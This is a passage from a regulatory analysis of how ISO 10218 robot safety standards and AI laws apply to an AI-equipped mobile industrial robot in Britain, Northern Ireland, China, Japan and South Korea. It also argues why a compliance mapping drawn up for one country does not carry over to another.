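Britain's acceptance of the CE mark refers to the old Machinery Directive, which the EU replaces on 20 January 2027. Without a change in British law, machines meeting the new EU regulation would have lost access to Great Britain that day. The Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Supply of Machinery (Safety) (Amendment etc.)* (2026) calls this a "regulatory cliff edge". Parliament has approved a fix, the UK Government's *The Supply of Machinery (Safety) (Amendment etc.) and the EU Machinery Regulation* (2026), which takes effect on the same date. A manufacturer will then have three main routes into Great Britain:

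| Route | Requirements | Mark | Standards that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 2008 regulations | UKCA, the British mark | Designated standards, with ISO 10218 currently in its 2011 edition |
| EU | EU Machinery Regulation | CE | Standards the Commission cites under the new regulation |
| Mixed | EU Machinery Regulation | UKCA | The same as for the EU route |

Manufacturers that also sell in the EU will probably choose the EU route because it avoids a second assessment. They need to provide the declaration and instructions in English and keep the technical documentation available for at least ten years. Under the new British provisions, EU standards determine which assessment procedure some manufacturers may follow, but the provisions do not expressly require inspectors to presume that a machine meeting those standards is safe. Inspectors would probably still give the standards great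 weight.

The British route has older and in some ways easier requirements. It has no equivalent of the EU's detailed section on protecting software against corruption, and machine learning does not by itself trigger an examination by an outside body. If a robot's person-detecting model kept learning during use and was the only protection for people in the aisle, the EU regulation would require an outside body to examine that system. Under the British route, the manufacturer could generally carry out the robot's assessment, but would still have to show that the control system was safe and reliable.

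This difference may not last. The UK government has promised measures similar to the EU's as soon as parliamentary time allows. In its *Government response to the call for evidence on machinery safety legislation* (2026), 43 of 48 respondents supported that approach, and the two that opposed it wanted stricter rules than the EU's. The government will not copy the EU regulation word for word, because the British text has to leave out EU institutions and provide for British assessment bodies and the UKCA mark.

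After an accident, British law can be harder on an employer than American law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers so far as is reasonably practicable. If prosecuted, an employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more, whereas under the American general duty clause OSHA must prove that a feasible measure existed. The Act places a similar duty on manufacturers of equipment for use at work. A court can consider the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 as evidence of good practice whether or not the government has designated it.

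### Northern Ireland

The EU Machinery Regulation will apply directly in Northern Ireland from 20 January 2027 under the Windsor Framework, the UK-EU agreement on trade there, and will replace the 2008 regulations there. The Health and Safety Executive for Northern Ireland will enforce the new rules for machines used at work, and a manufacturer that breaks them can face an unlimited fine or up to two years in prison. According to BSI's foreword to ISO 10218-1, Annex ZA, the table linking the standard to EU law, remains valid for the Northern Ireland market.

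A manufacturer that needs an outside examination can use a British body for Northern Ireland, but then has to add a UK(NI) mark beside the CE mark. This works for a robot sold only in Northern Ireland. To sell it in Dublin as well, the manufacturer needs a body that the EU recognises.

Allister, in *Submission from MR Jim Allister KC, Member of Parliament for North Antrim*, objects that people in Northern Ireland had no vote on these rules, and that the government estimated the cost of enforcing them but not of complying with them. The Department for Business and Trade replied that the vast majority of businesses in both Northern Ireland and Great Britain already follow EU requirements and plan to continue. That makes a large competitive disadvantage unlikely, but it doesn't answer the objection about the lack of a vote or provide an estimate of compliance costs.

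The EU AI Act does not apply in Northern Ireland. The EU thinks it should, and the UK has not decided, according to the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). But whatever the UK decides, requirements for high-risk AI will apply there through the Machinery Regulation by August 2028, because the EU has decided to move machinery out of the Act's main framework. The British government expects few machines to meet the high-risk threshold at first.

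In Belfast, EU requirements could therefore apply to the robot's camera model when it protects people from collisions, but not when the factory uses the same camera to measure how quickly they work. In Dublin, the AI Act would cover measuring work speed too.

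## Robots and AI under Chinese, Japanese and South Korean rules

A manufacturer that ships the example robot to Shenzhen must by law follow a robot safety standard, but the binding Chinese text for the arm comes from a 2006 edition of ISO 10218. Japan and South Korea, like the United States, put more of the responsibility on the employer, but they also have workplace rules written specifically for industrial robots, which the United States lacks. Both countries have new AI laws too, but these barely affect a robot in a factory.

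### Mandatory and recommended standards in China

The prefix of a Chinese national standard shows its legal force. GB marks a mandatory standard, and the Standardization Law prohibits making, importing or selling products that don't meet it. GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies may ignore. A recommended standard can still bind a company that declares publicly or promises in a contract that its product complies. Manufacturers must also follow a recommended standard if a mandatory one cites it as a requirement. Ministries also issue industry standards, with prefixes such as SJ/T for electronics, and associations publish voluntary group standards.

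Many Chinese machine safety standards are translations of ISO texts, often of older editions:

| Chinese standard | Force | ISO text it follows |
|---|---|---|
| GB 11291.1-2011, the robot | Mandatory | ISO 10218-1:2006 |
| GB 11291.2-2013, robot systems and integration | Mandatory | ISO 10218-2:2011 |
| GB/T 15706-2012, risk assessment | Recommended | ISO 12100:2010 |
| GB/T 16855.1-2018, control systems | Recommended | ISO 13849-1:2015 |
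| GB/T 36008-2018, collaborative robots | Recommended | ISO/TS 15066:2016 |

GB 11291.1-2011 has the same technical content as ISO 10218-1:2006, so the Chinese standard is two editions behind ISO. Anyone adapting a mapping from ISO 10218-1:2025 to the Chinese standard therefore has to compare the clauses again rather than just change the standard number.

The 2011 edition of GB 11291.1 was still in use in mid-2026. *东莞优品 工业机器人* (Tan and Zhou [谭 and 周], 2026), a draft group standard for a local quality label in Dongguan, cites GB 11291.1 without a date. An undated reference means the latest edition, so the label's requirements would change automatically if China replaced that edition.

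A replacement for the 2011 text of GB 11291.1 may be close. The market regulator approved a batch of 515 national standards and guidance documents in autumn 2026. Li (李, 2026), in *涉安全生产、高新技术等领域 一批国家标准发布*, mentions "robots for industrial environments" among their subjects, a phrase that also appears in the title of GB 11291.1. Li doesn't give a standard number or edition, and lists the robot standards separately from the mandatory ones. A compliance team should check the national standards database before relying on the 2011 text or its mandatory status.

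### What ISO 10218:2025 is worth in Shenzhen

In China, a manufacturer that meets ISO 10218:2025 must also show that it meets the older GB 11291 standards while they remain in force. It can reuse most of its test results to do this.

The lower default performance level for Class I robots may not satisfy GB 11291.2, which follows the 2011 edition. The example robot's arm is Class II, so the team mainly has to check that the arm's safety circuits are category 3. The wheeled base needs separate evidence, as it does everywhere.

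China also certifies robots through the China Robot (CR) certification, which several government departments launched together in 2016. Xu, Fang and Liu (许, 方 and 柳, 2026), in *活力中国调研行丨机器人上岗前有一套“全面体检”*, describe how a Shanghai institute tests robots for it. Every robot must pass safety and electromagnetic compatibility tests, and the manufacturer can also choose to have it graded on reliability, information security, functional safety and intelligence.

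Hu (胡, 2026) reports in *国产机器人拿到全球 “安全通行证”，可直接落地欧美工厂* that the certification is voluntary. The article covers a Chinese robot that obtained certificates for China, the EU and the United States. It describes separate examinations, although its headline calls the certificates a global "safety pass". An industry insider in the article compares the work to doing one's homework again from each agency's own textbook. A mapping can reduce this repeated work but not eliminate it.

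A CR certificate is more useful than a logo because it lists the standards used for certification. The certificate for a Fairino collaborative arm (法奥意威, 2022) lists GB 11291.1-2011 and six recommended standards, including those on risk assessment, control systems and collaborative robots. Certification combined a test of the arm model, a factory inspection and later surveillance. GB 11291.2 isn't listed, probably because the certificate covers only the arm. A factory that fitted a gripper to this arm would still need evidence about the complete application.

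None of the standards on that certificate covers trained models. China's best-known binding AI rules mostly concern online services, so they don't fill the gap either. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI, for example, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and would probably not cover a robot used only by a factory's own staff.

### The plan for 100 humanoid standards

China is writing standards for humanoids much faster than it is updating those for industrial arms. In February 2026 a technical committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a "standards system", a plan of the subjects that need standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reports in *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* that more than 120 research institutes, companies and users took part.

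The ministry followed this in August with a draft guideline for the whole industry, which proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028. *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (Zhou [周], 2026) lists the guideline's six areas: common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. The ethics standards would cover limits on developing and using humanoids, and assessments of their social effects. The draft also proposes a unique identifier for each robot.

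The target of 100 is less ambitious than it sounds because, according to Xinhua, more than 100 humanoid standards were already in development or early research in China and abroad. The ministry took comments until 23 September and doesn't seem to have published a final version by early December, so the target remains a proposal.

Meanwhile, on 16 November the ministry (工业和信息化部, 2026) announced 274 new industry standards for sectors from textiles to telecommunications. The financial site CNFOL (中金在线) reports in *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026) that five of them are for humanoid robots and took effect at once. They cover powered joints, dexterous hands, training sites, training data and an intelligence scale from L0 to L5. All five have the "/T" suffix, which means they are recommended, not mandatory.

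### Six national standards, mostly about performance

The State Administration for Market Regulation, which is separate from the industry ministry, approved the first six national standards for humanoids in autumn 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2027. They did not result from the August plan, since the ministry's consultation ended only in late September. Five belong to a series of technical requirements and cover general rules, environmental perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, and manipulation. The sixth covers platforms for testing humanoids in simulation.

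All six national standards for humanoid robots are recommended standards, according to Anhuinews' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026). The part on perception, GB/T 48317.2, covers what a robot's sensing system can do and how well. It is meant to make products easier to compare, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

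Beijing Daily (北京日报), in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), interviewed E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the organisation that led the drafting of the motion control part. The figures in the article include these:

- The robot updates the data on its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second.
- It can walk steadily at 1 metre per second or more on flat ground without a load.
- It succeeds in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object with one arm, and 85% for soft or fragile objects.
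- It extracts and combines information with at least 95% accuracy.
- Near people, it should walk no faster than 0.5 metres per second.

Only the last figure, the recommended speed, is directly about safety. Beijing Daily calls it a "red line", which is too strong because the standard itself is also only recommended. Keeping to that speed would help in a collision but not much in a fall, because a falling humanoid hits hard even if it was walking slowly.

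E Lei describes the figures as minimums, and they are reasonable ones for usefulness, since a robot that drops one rigid part in ten may still be worth having. They would be far too weak as evidence for a safety function. A person detector that was 95% accurate, in the sense of missing one person in 20, would be about a million times worse than the example robot needs for PL d. "Performance" in the Chinese standard and "performance level" in ISO 13849-1 therefore should not go in the same row of a mapping.

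It is easy to make the same mistake with the L0 to L5 scale. It grades perception, learning, execution and interaction, so a high grade means a more capable robot, whose behaviour may also be harder to predict. Gasgoo reports that a national guidance document on grading embodied intelligence has reached the approval stage, so there may soon be a second scale.

| Chinese document | Main subject | Relevance to safety or ethics |
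|---|---|---|
| Five-part national series, including GB/T 48317.2 | Performance | A recommended speed near people |
| National standard on simulation platforms | Test methods | Indirect |
| Industry standards on joints and hands | Performance and interfaces | Indirect |
| Industry standard on intelligence grades | Capability | None directly |
| Industry standard on training sites | Layout and equipment | Protection at the site |
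| Industry standard on training data | Data quality and traceability | Privacy and data security |
| August draft guideline | Plan for future standards | Safety and ethics are one of six areas |

The standard on training data may be the most useful to a team that must satisfy an AI framework. It covers collection, labelling, quality checks, traceability and deletion, none of which has a clause in ISO 10218. The example robot's manufacturer could use the same method for the pictures that train its camera model, even though the robot isn't a humanoid.

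Another recent standard gives every humanoid robot an identity number that it keeps from manufacture to scrapping. Guo (郭, 2026), in *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善*, quotes a deputy director of a state standards institute on the reasons, which include collisions, loss of control and disputes over who is responsible after an algorithm update. The number would help investigators identify the robot, but not the model version it was running.

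According to Beijing Daily, the drafters found no comparable foreign standard to adopt for the decision-making part of the national series. A company that maps this part will therefore have no ISO original to consult, whereas GB 11291.1 has one.

### Japan's 80-watt threshold

Japan's rules on industrial robots are in the Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health, which binds employers. The ordinance defines an industrial robot as a machine that has a manipulator and a memory and moves the manipulator automatically according to the stored information. A 1983 ministerial notice exempts some machines, including those whose most powerful drive motor has a rated output of 80 watts or less.

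The 80-watt threshold is a crude measure of danger. Power is force multiplied by speed, so an 80-watt motor moving an arm at 0.25 metres per second could in theory push with 320 newtons. The limit for a Class I robot under ISO 10218:2025 is 50 newtons. A slow arm with strong gears could therefore be exempt from the Japanese robot rules and still belong to the more dangerous of the two ISO classes. An arm with six 80-watt motors is also exempt, because only the largest motor counts. The employer's general safety duties still apply to exempt machines.

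The example robot lifts heavy parts, so its arm almost certainly has a motor above 80 watts. The definition was written for recorded movements, but the weights of a vision-language-action model are also stored information. It would be odd to exempt a robot because it uses weights instead of recorded movements, since that makes it less predictable.

For robots above the threshold, the employer has several duties:

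- If contact with the running robot could endanger workers, the employer must put up a fence or enclosure or take other necessary measures (Article 150-4).
- Anyone who sets, changes or checks the arm's movements within its reach needs special training.
- The employer must write rules for such work, covering things like the arm's speed and what to do if something goes wrong.

Updates to the example robot's models don't fit these rules well. A new version can change every movement of the arm, but the manufacturer installs it over a network and nobody stands within the arm's reach, so the rules on special training don't apply. Under the ordinance, employers should also assess risks when they introduce or change equipment, and a sensible employer would treat a new model as a change.

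### Working without a fence since 2013

For years, companies in Japan understood Article 150-4 to mean that any robot above 80 watts had to work behind a fence. In December 2013, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare issued a notice that changed this interpretation and what an employer may do with a robot above 80 watts. The threshold still determines which machines the robot rules cover, although people sometimes describe the notice as the end of the 80-watt rule.

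The notice gives employers two ways to do without a fence. One is to assess the risks and take measures based on that assessment. If the employer can then conclude that contact with the robot no longer endangers workers, Article 150-4 doesn't require a fence. The employer must keep a record of the result.

Under the other route, the robot's designer, manufacturer and installer follow ISO 10218-1:2011 and ISO 10218-2:2011 and draw up technical files and declarations of conformity. The employer then uses the robot within its specified conditions. This resembles the EU's presumption of conformity, but it protects the employer and comes from an administrative notice that names those two specific editions.

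Japanese Industrial Standards (JIS) are voluntary unless a law refers to them. JIS B 8433-1 and -2, from 2015, correspond to the 2011 editions of ISO 10218, and JIS B 9700 corresponds to ISO 12100.

A robot that meets only ISO 10218:2025 may be sold in Japan, because the law doesn't require a certificate for industrial robots. The factory in Nagoya still has to decide whether it needs a fence. The wording of the 2013 notice doesn't cover a declaration that cites only the 2025 edition, so the factory would do better to rely on its own risk assessment, which it needs for the driving anyway, and use the ISO documents as evidence.

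An employer that breaks Article 150-4 can face a fine of up to 500,000 yen or up to six months in prison.

### Japan's AI law has no penalties

Japan's Act on the Promotion of Research, Development and Utilisation of AI-Related Technologies came fully into force on 1 September 2025. It creates a headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to prepare a national AI plan and guidelines. Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with government measures. The government may investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and interests, and give advice or guidance. The law has no high-risk category, conformity assessment or fines.

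Its definition of AI is broad enough to include both of the example robot's models, but this has few consequences. The government's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business contain more practical advice, and NIST lists a crosswalk for them.

The light approach is easier to defend for robots than for many other uses of AI. If a robot injures somebody, the workplace rules and product liability law apply whether or not a trained model caused the accident. The approach works less well before an accident, because nothing in the AI law obliges a model developer to tell the robot's manufacturer how often the model fails.

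### South Korea's fence and notification rules

In November 2023 an industrial robot at a produce plant in South Gyeongsang province crushed a man who was inspecting it. The robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets, and police suspected that it had identified him as a box.

South Korea's fencing rules are stricter than Japan's. Article 223 of the Rules on Occupational Safety and Health Standards requires a fence at least 1.8 metres high around an operating industrial robot, though the fence may be lower where its height makes no difference to the danger. Where a conveyor or something similar leaves no room for a fence, the employer must install a safety mat, light curtain or other sensing device instead.

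The factory in Ulsan cannot fence in a robot that drives through the aisles, so it would need the exception in the same article. The exception applies if the labour minister recognises that the robot meets the safety requirements of Korean standards or of internationally accepted ones. Korea's version of ISO 10218-2 dates from 2012 and follows the 2011 edition. The 2025 edition could qualify as an international standard, but only once the minister recognises that the robot meets it.

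Industrial robots also need a safety notification before sale. The manufacturer or importer checks the robot against the labour ministry's criteria, reports the result and applies the KCs mark. This procedure is compulsory, although its Korean name translates roughly as "voluntary safety confirmation". "Voluntary" means that the manufacturer does the checking, whereas more dangerous machines such as presses need certification by an outside body. The ministry's description of the category has referred to fixed robots with three or more axes, so the manufacturer of the example robot should ask whether an arm on a moving base counts.

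After installation, the employer must have the robot inspected within three years and then every two years. Inspections can reveal worn brakes or a missing guard. If the AI model that processes the robot's camera images is updated every month, it will change about 24 times between one two-yearly inspection and the next.

A robot covered by South Korea's notification scheme can't lawfully go on sale there if it meets only ISO 10218:2025. The manufacturer could use its ISO test results to show that the robot meets the ministry's criteria, but would have to check every difference between the standard and those criteria. Even if the robot had the KCs mark, the factory would need a fence until the minister recognised the exception.

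### Robots on the pavement

Outdoor mobile robots, such as delivery robots, fall under a different law. The Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act, as amended from November 2023, creates a safety certification for them. A certified robot may use pavements, and the Road Traffic Act treats it much like a pedestrian. The scheme covers robots of up to 500 kg and 15 km per hour. The tests include speed, the emergency stop and crossing the road, and the operator must carry insurance.

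The example robot doesn't need this certificate inside the factory, but it would probably need one to carry parts along a public pavement to a second building. ISO 10218 would be little help in getting the certificate, which is about moving safely among the public, because the standard excludes both mobility and public access.

### Whether the AI Basic Act reaches robots

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if it is likely to significantly affect, or pose a risk to, human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and is used in an area that the law lists. These areas include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, public services, the assessment of school pupils, and decisions about people such as hiring and lending. The government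 can add areas by presidential decree.

The example robot's camera model easily meets the condition on physical safety, but manufacturing isn't on the list and neither are robots. The category can still reach a robot through the way somebody uses it:

| Use of the robot | High-impact AI? |
|---|---|
| Carries parts in a factory | Probably not |
| Handles safety tasks in a nuclear plant | Probably |
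| Its camera is used to decide whose contract to renew | Possibly, as a decision affecting a person's rights |
| Delivers parcels on the pavement | Unclear; transport is listed, but the law may not treat the robot as a vehicle |

If the factory's robot did count as high-impact, its provider would have to manage risks, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. These duties would map fairly well to the NIST framework. A company that isn't sure whether its system is high-impact can ask the science ministry to confirm.

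The law also requires companies to tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI. The definition covers text, sound, images, video and "other" outputs. A robot that answers workers in generated speech would probably qualify, and a vision-language-action model arguably does too, since it generates movements. A notice in the handbook and on the robot's screen would be a cheap precaution. Fines under the Act can reach 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

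The produce plant's robot would probably not have been high-impact AI if the AI Basic Act had been in force in 2023, even though a recognition error may have killed a man. Fences and rules on stopping a robot before maintenance are usually the right protection for a robot that stays in one place, and the law's defenders could argue that they were in this case. That argument is weaker for the example robot, because it works without a fence and neither Article 223 nor the Act limits how often its camera model may miss a person.

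## Why an exact mapping does not carry across borders

Suppose the compliance team finishes a mapping for a factory in Germany, has a lawyer check every row, and then copies it for the factory in Ulsan. Both factories get the same robot with the same test reports, but some of the rows will be false in Ulsan. The argument has three premises:

1. A row in a compliance mapping links a standard to a legal duty. It claims that a company that meets a particular clause has met the duty, or gone some way towards meeting it.
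2. Whether that claim is true depends on the law as well as on the wording of the clause.
3. The law differs between countries.

It follows that a row can be true in one country and false in another even if the clause is identical in both. For the example robot, the law differs in at least five ways:

- **What it regulates.** EU machinery law regulates a product, American workplace law regulates a workplace, the AI Act regulates AI systems, and California's SB 53 regulates the developers of large models.
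- **What effect it gives a standard.** Meeting a robot standard can create a presumption in Germany, serve as evidence in Ohio and be an obligation in Shenzhen.
- **Which edition it recognises.** The editions of ISO 10218 in use around the world date from 2006, 2011 and 2025.
- **Who has to assess the robot.** This can be the manufacturer, the employer, an engineer or an outside body.
- **Which harms count.** Filming the staff all day matters under the AI Act, while the American general duty clause covers only death and serious physical harm.

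The first premise doesn't hold for every mapping, because many don't mention legal duties. NIST's crosswalks link one voluntary document to another, and the robot's speed monitor supports Measure 2.6, the NIST framework's safety outcome, in both Nagoya and Ohio. Mappings like these do carry across borders. But a manufacturer usually wants to know whether it may sell the robot, and its customers want to know whether they may run it. The argument applies once a team adds a "complies with" column to answer those questions.

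### Identical texts

Standards bodies in different countries often publish identical text, which seems to weaken the second premise. The Vienna Agreement (ISO and CEN, 2001) recognises the primacy of international standards and lets either body lead work on a standard, which both then approve at the same time.

CENELEC has a similar arrangement with IEC, called the Frankfurt Agreement. According to CEN-CENELEC, 80% of CENELEC standards are identical to IEC publications or based on them. A standard's name may not show that it came from IEC. IBF Solutions counts 600 standards on the EU's list for low-voltage equipment. Almost 500 of them began at IEC, but only 60 have ISO or IEC in their names.

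These agreements make the technical part of a mapping much easier to reuse within Europe, but they don't bind standards bodies in the United States, Canada, China, Japan or South Korea, which decide for themselves what to adopt and when. Canada's robot standard adds requirements for users to the ISO text, according to *Safety standards*, a web page by the Danish robot manufacturer Universal Robots. The page also lists the Chinese translations of ISO 10218 by number (one is misprinted) but omits the ISO editions they follow, so a reader could easily assume that the Chinese text matches the current ISO one.

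The Vienna Agreement also allows European standards to differ from international ones. ISO and CEN acknowledge that the single market may have particular needs, and either body may proceed separately if it isn't satisfied with the results of their joint work. AI standards have already diverged in this way. CEN adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changes, but the European Commission still asked for a different standard, EN 18286, to support the AI Act.

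A standard's legal effect can change while its text stays the same, as happened with the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 when the European Commission cited it on 7 September 2026. This is good evidence for the second premise, and it also means that a mapping can become wrong within a single country.

### World trade rules

The World Trade Organization (WTO) tries to reduce the differences in the third premise. Its members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. If a regulation serves an aim such as safety and follows the relevant international standard, other members must presume that it creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade, though they can try to prove otherwise. This presumption comes from Article 2.5 of the agreement on technical barriers to trade, which is part of the *Agreement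 Establishing the World Trade Organization*.

Article 2.5 resembles the EU's presumption of conformity, but it protects a government instead of a manufacturer. South Korea could invoke it if another country challenged a Korean regulation. The robot's manufacturer couldn't show it to an inspector in Ulsan as proof that the robot is safe. If the manufacturer thought the Korean rules were unfair, it would have to persuade its own government to raise the matter.

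The WTO rules also leave room for all five differences. A government that uses a standard as a basis may still add to it or leave parts out, and the rules set no deadline for moving to a new edition. China, for example, based its mandatory robot standard on an old ISO text. The agreement defines a technical regulation in terms of products and how companies make them, so a rule that requires an employer to fence off a robot may not count as one. National security is a legitimate aim under the agreement, and the FCC cites it as the reason for its ban on new foreign-made robots.

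The rules probably prevent some divergence, since a government that ignored ISO 10218 completely would have to be ready to explain why. But they don't make national laws the same, and an exact mapping needs the laws to be the same in the respects that matter for each row.

In the EU, a row on product safety that is true in Germany is also true in Ireland because both countries have the same machinery law. A shared standard alone would not have achieved this. The EU's 2006 directive harmonised the safety requirements for machinery to remove obstacles to trade between members, according to the regulation that will replace it.

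### Agreements on test results

A mutual recognition agreement lets a laboratory in one country carry out assessments that another country requires, but under most such agreements each side keeps its own requirements. The 1998 *Agreement on mutual recognition between the European Community and Canada* explicitly excludes "mutual acceptance of standards or technical regulations". Under a protocol in the newer trade agreement between the EU and Canada, a European laboratory can test a product for Canada, but tests it against Canadian rules (Global Affairs Canada, *Text of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement*).

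Switzerland has a much closer arrangement with the EU. For machinery and most other products in their agreement, the two sides treat each other's rules as equivalent, so one assessment is enough for both markets. *MRA Switzerland*, a page from the Swiss economic affairs ministry (SECO), adds that this holds wherever the product was made. A mapping from ISO 10218 to EU machinery law should therefore be nearly as useful in Switzerland as in the EU.

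The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists the sectors that the EU's agreements cover:

| Partner | Machinery covered? | AI covered? | What the agreement does for a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Yes | No | One assessment can serve both markets |
| Canada | Yes | No | A recognised body can test for the other side's market, against that side's rules |
| Japan | No | No | Can help with electrical and radio tests |
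| United States | No | No | Can help with radio and electromagnetic tests |

The OECD's list includes New Zealand, whose agreements with the EU also cover machinery, but has no entry for China, South Korea or the United Kingdom.

The *Agreement on mutual recognition between the European Community and the United States* has never included machinery. It originally had annexes on six sectors, from telecommunications equipment to medical devices. One of them was electrical safety, which would have been useful for robots, but the OECD no longer lists it. *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, proposes adding an annex for machinery and electrical equipment.

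Even the agreements that cover machinery help the example robot less than they appear to in the table. They are useful when the importing country requires an outside body to assess a product before sale, and few of these countries require that for an ordinary robot. In the EU, manufacturers usually assess their own robots, so there is no outside certificate to recognise. In Ontario, an engineer may have to review the robot before anyone uses it, but the review covers its installation in a particular factory, including the layout of the aisles, so a laboratory in Stuttgart can't do it before the robot leaves Germany.

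If the EU's rule on self-evolving behaviour required an outside body to examine the robot's camera model, a Swiss or Canadian body could in principle become eligible to do so under the agreements, but an American one could not.

Equivalence can also lapse. The Swiss agreement names the laws on each side, so the two sides have to update it when either passes a new one. In 2021 new EU rules on medical devices took effect without such an update, and Swiss device manufacturers lost their easy access to the EU market. Before the EU's machinery law changes in January 2027, a manufacturer that relies on the agreement should check that the agreement's machinery chapter refers to the new regulation.

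### The IECEE scheme

The IEC runs a certification system called IECEE, which comes closer to a test report that works everywhere. IECEE's *Taking conformity assessment further* (2019), a brochure, explains how its main scheme works:

1. A manufacturer applies to a certification body in any member country.
2. A laboratory tests the product against the relevant IEC standard, and also against the "national differences" that other countries have declared.
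3. The certification body issues a certificate and a test report, with a supplementary report on the national differences.
4. The manufacturer sends these to certification bodies in other countries, which normally grant their own marks within 15 working days without testing the product again.

The scheme's members include Germany, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, China, Japan and South Korea, which are all the countries where the example robot might work. The scheme has included IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, since March 2017 (IECEE, *IEC 60204-1:2016*). The manufacturer could therefore have the robot's wiring tested once and reuse the report in several countries.

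The robot's other safety evidence is less portable. IECEE's certification scheme is mainly for equipment used in places such as homes, offices, workshops and hospitals. Office and household equipment accounted for 60% of certificates from 2014 to 2018, while industrial automation's share was too small to be listed separately. In 2019 IECEE was still exploring whether to offer services in functional safety, the field that covers performance levels. A certificate for IEC 60204-1 is not evidence that the robot detects people.

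Members can also refuse some certificates. The Chinese certification body CQC accepts certificates based on tests that an outside expert carried out or witnessed at the manufacturer's premises. But according to CQC's *Principles for Recognizing CB Test Certificates*, a certificate can't be used for the CCC mark, China's compulsory product mark, if the manufacturer's staff did the tests under supervision. CQC could therefore treat two reports with identical measurements differently, depending on who did the testing.

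None of the 23 product categories in the brochure is for AI, and work on certifying AI is at an early stage. In September 2025 the IEC's Conformity Assessment Board, which oversees IECEE, looked for a way to help draft ISO/IEC 42007, a guide to designing assessment schemes for AI systems (IEC's *List of decisions from CAB meeting 58* (2025)). In March 2026 the board asked a working group to investigate AI "as it may apply" to its certification systems (IEC's *List of the decision taken at the CAB meeting 59* (2026)), which could mean certifying products that contain AI or using AI to certify products.

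A more basic proposal followed in July 2026. ISS's *ISO/IEC NP 26741*, an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, outlines a planned standard on how to describe an AI system that will be assessed. Such a standard is necessary because, before two countries can accept the same certificate for the example robot, they have to agree whether the certificate covers the camera model, this month's version of that model, or the whole robot.

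### The example robot in seven places

The table is current as of early December 2026. The edition column lists editions of ISO 10218, and "assessor" means whoever has to check the robot before people work with it.

| Place | Main duty holder | Recognised edition | Assessor | AI-specific duty on the robot | Date to note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (EU) | Manufacturer | 2011 or 2025, for a presumption | Usually the manufacturer | High-risk requirements to come through machinery law | 20 January 2027: new regulation applies and the current list of standards ends |
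| Ohio | Employer | OSHA lists the American version of 2011, as guidance | Nobody for the whole robot; a laboratory for electrical safety | None | 28 July 2026: FCC ban on new foreign-made models |
| Ontario | Employer | Canadian version of 2011 | An engineer, unless documents show that the equipment meets current standards | None | No fixed date; recheck after any modification |
| Birmingham | Manufacturer, then employer | 2011 on the British list | Usually the manufacturer | None | 20 January 2027: machines that meet the new EU regulation become acceptable |
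| Shenzhen | Manufacturer or importer | 2006 for the arm, 2011 for the application; both mandatory | Manufacturer; robot certification is voluntary | Probably none inside a factory | Autumn 2026: approval of a standard that may replace the text for the arm |
| Nagoya | Employer | 2011, named in a ministry notice | Employer, or the manufacturer by declaration | Cooperation with government measures, without penalties | December 2013: the notice |
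| Ulsan | Manufacturer and employer | Korean version of 2011; others if the minister recognises the robot's compliance | Manufacturer before sale; the minister for work without a fence | Probably only a notice about generative AI, if that | 22 January 2026: AI Basic Act takes effect |

The 2025 edition is the best technical guide of the three, but it has a formal effect of its own only in Germany. A manufacturer that tests only against that edition will have done the engineering well but will still have paperwork to complete in most of the other places. The table's AI column has the fewest entries, which shortens the mapping but does not improve the camera model's ability to detect people.

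The table is also a simplification, because employers have safety duties in Germany and Shenzhen too, and manufacturers can be sued in Ohio. Its dates will need checking again within weeks, because the EU and British entries both change in January.

### One row, five answers

Suppose the German mapping contains this row: "A protective stop that meets ISO 10218-2:2025 allows people to work near the arm without a fence." The robot is parked at a machine while its arm moves parts, and a laser scanner stops the arm when somebody comes too close. The test report shows that the stop reaches PL d and that the arm stops before an approaching person can reach it.

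The row holds in Germany for now because the arm has a presumption of conformity. This presumption ends on 20 January 2027 unless the Commission has cited the standard under the new regulation by then. The manufacturer could still use the test report to help show that the arm is safe, but would have to make the case itself.

In Ohio, the report is good evidence that the scanner satisfies the machine guarding rule, but nobody has to presume that it does. The row also needs a warning that it doesn't apply to a technician changing the gripper, who has to lock out the power first.

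The mandatory Chinese standard for robot applications follows the 2011 edition, which generally calls for a category 3 circuit as well as performance level (PL) d. Designers can reach PL d with other circuit structures, so if the report gives only the PL, a manufacturer in Shenzhen can't tell from it whether the robot meets the Chinese standard.

The factory in Nagoya can't rely on the row as it stands, because the Japanese notice on working without a fence names the 2011 editions. The employer can still do without a fence if its own risk assessment justifies it, but the standard and the test report can only serve as evidence for that assessment.

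In Ulsan, the row in the mapping does not hold until the labour minister recognises that the robot meets suitable standards. A factory there that relied on the German mapping would break Korean law as soon as it switched the robot on, even though the robot's arm stops as quickly as the one in Germany.

A mapping in the style of IR 8477, NIST's method for describing relationships, would not show these differences. For all five places, it would record that the protective stop "supports (example of)" the aim of keeping people from being hit. The method has no code for "the authorities must presume this" or "only if the minister agrees".

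### A common core and a legal layer for each country

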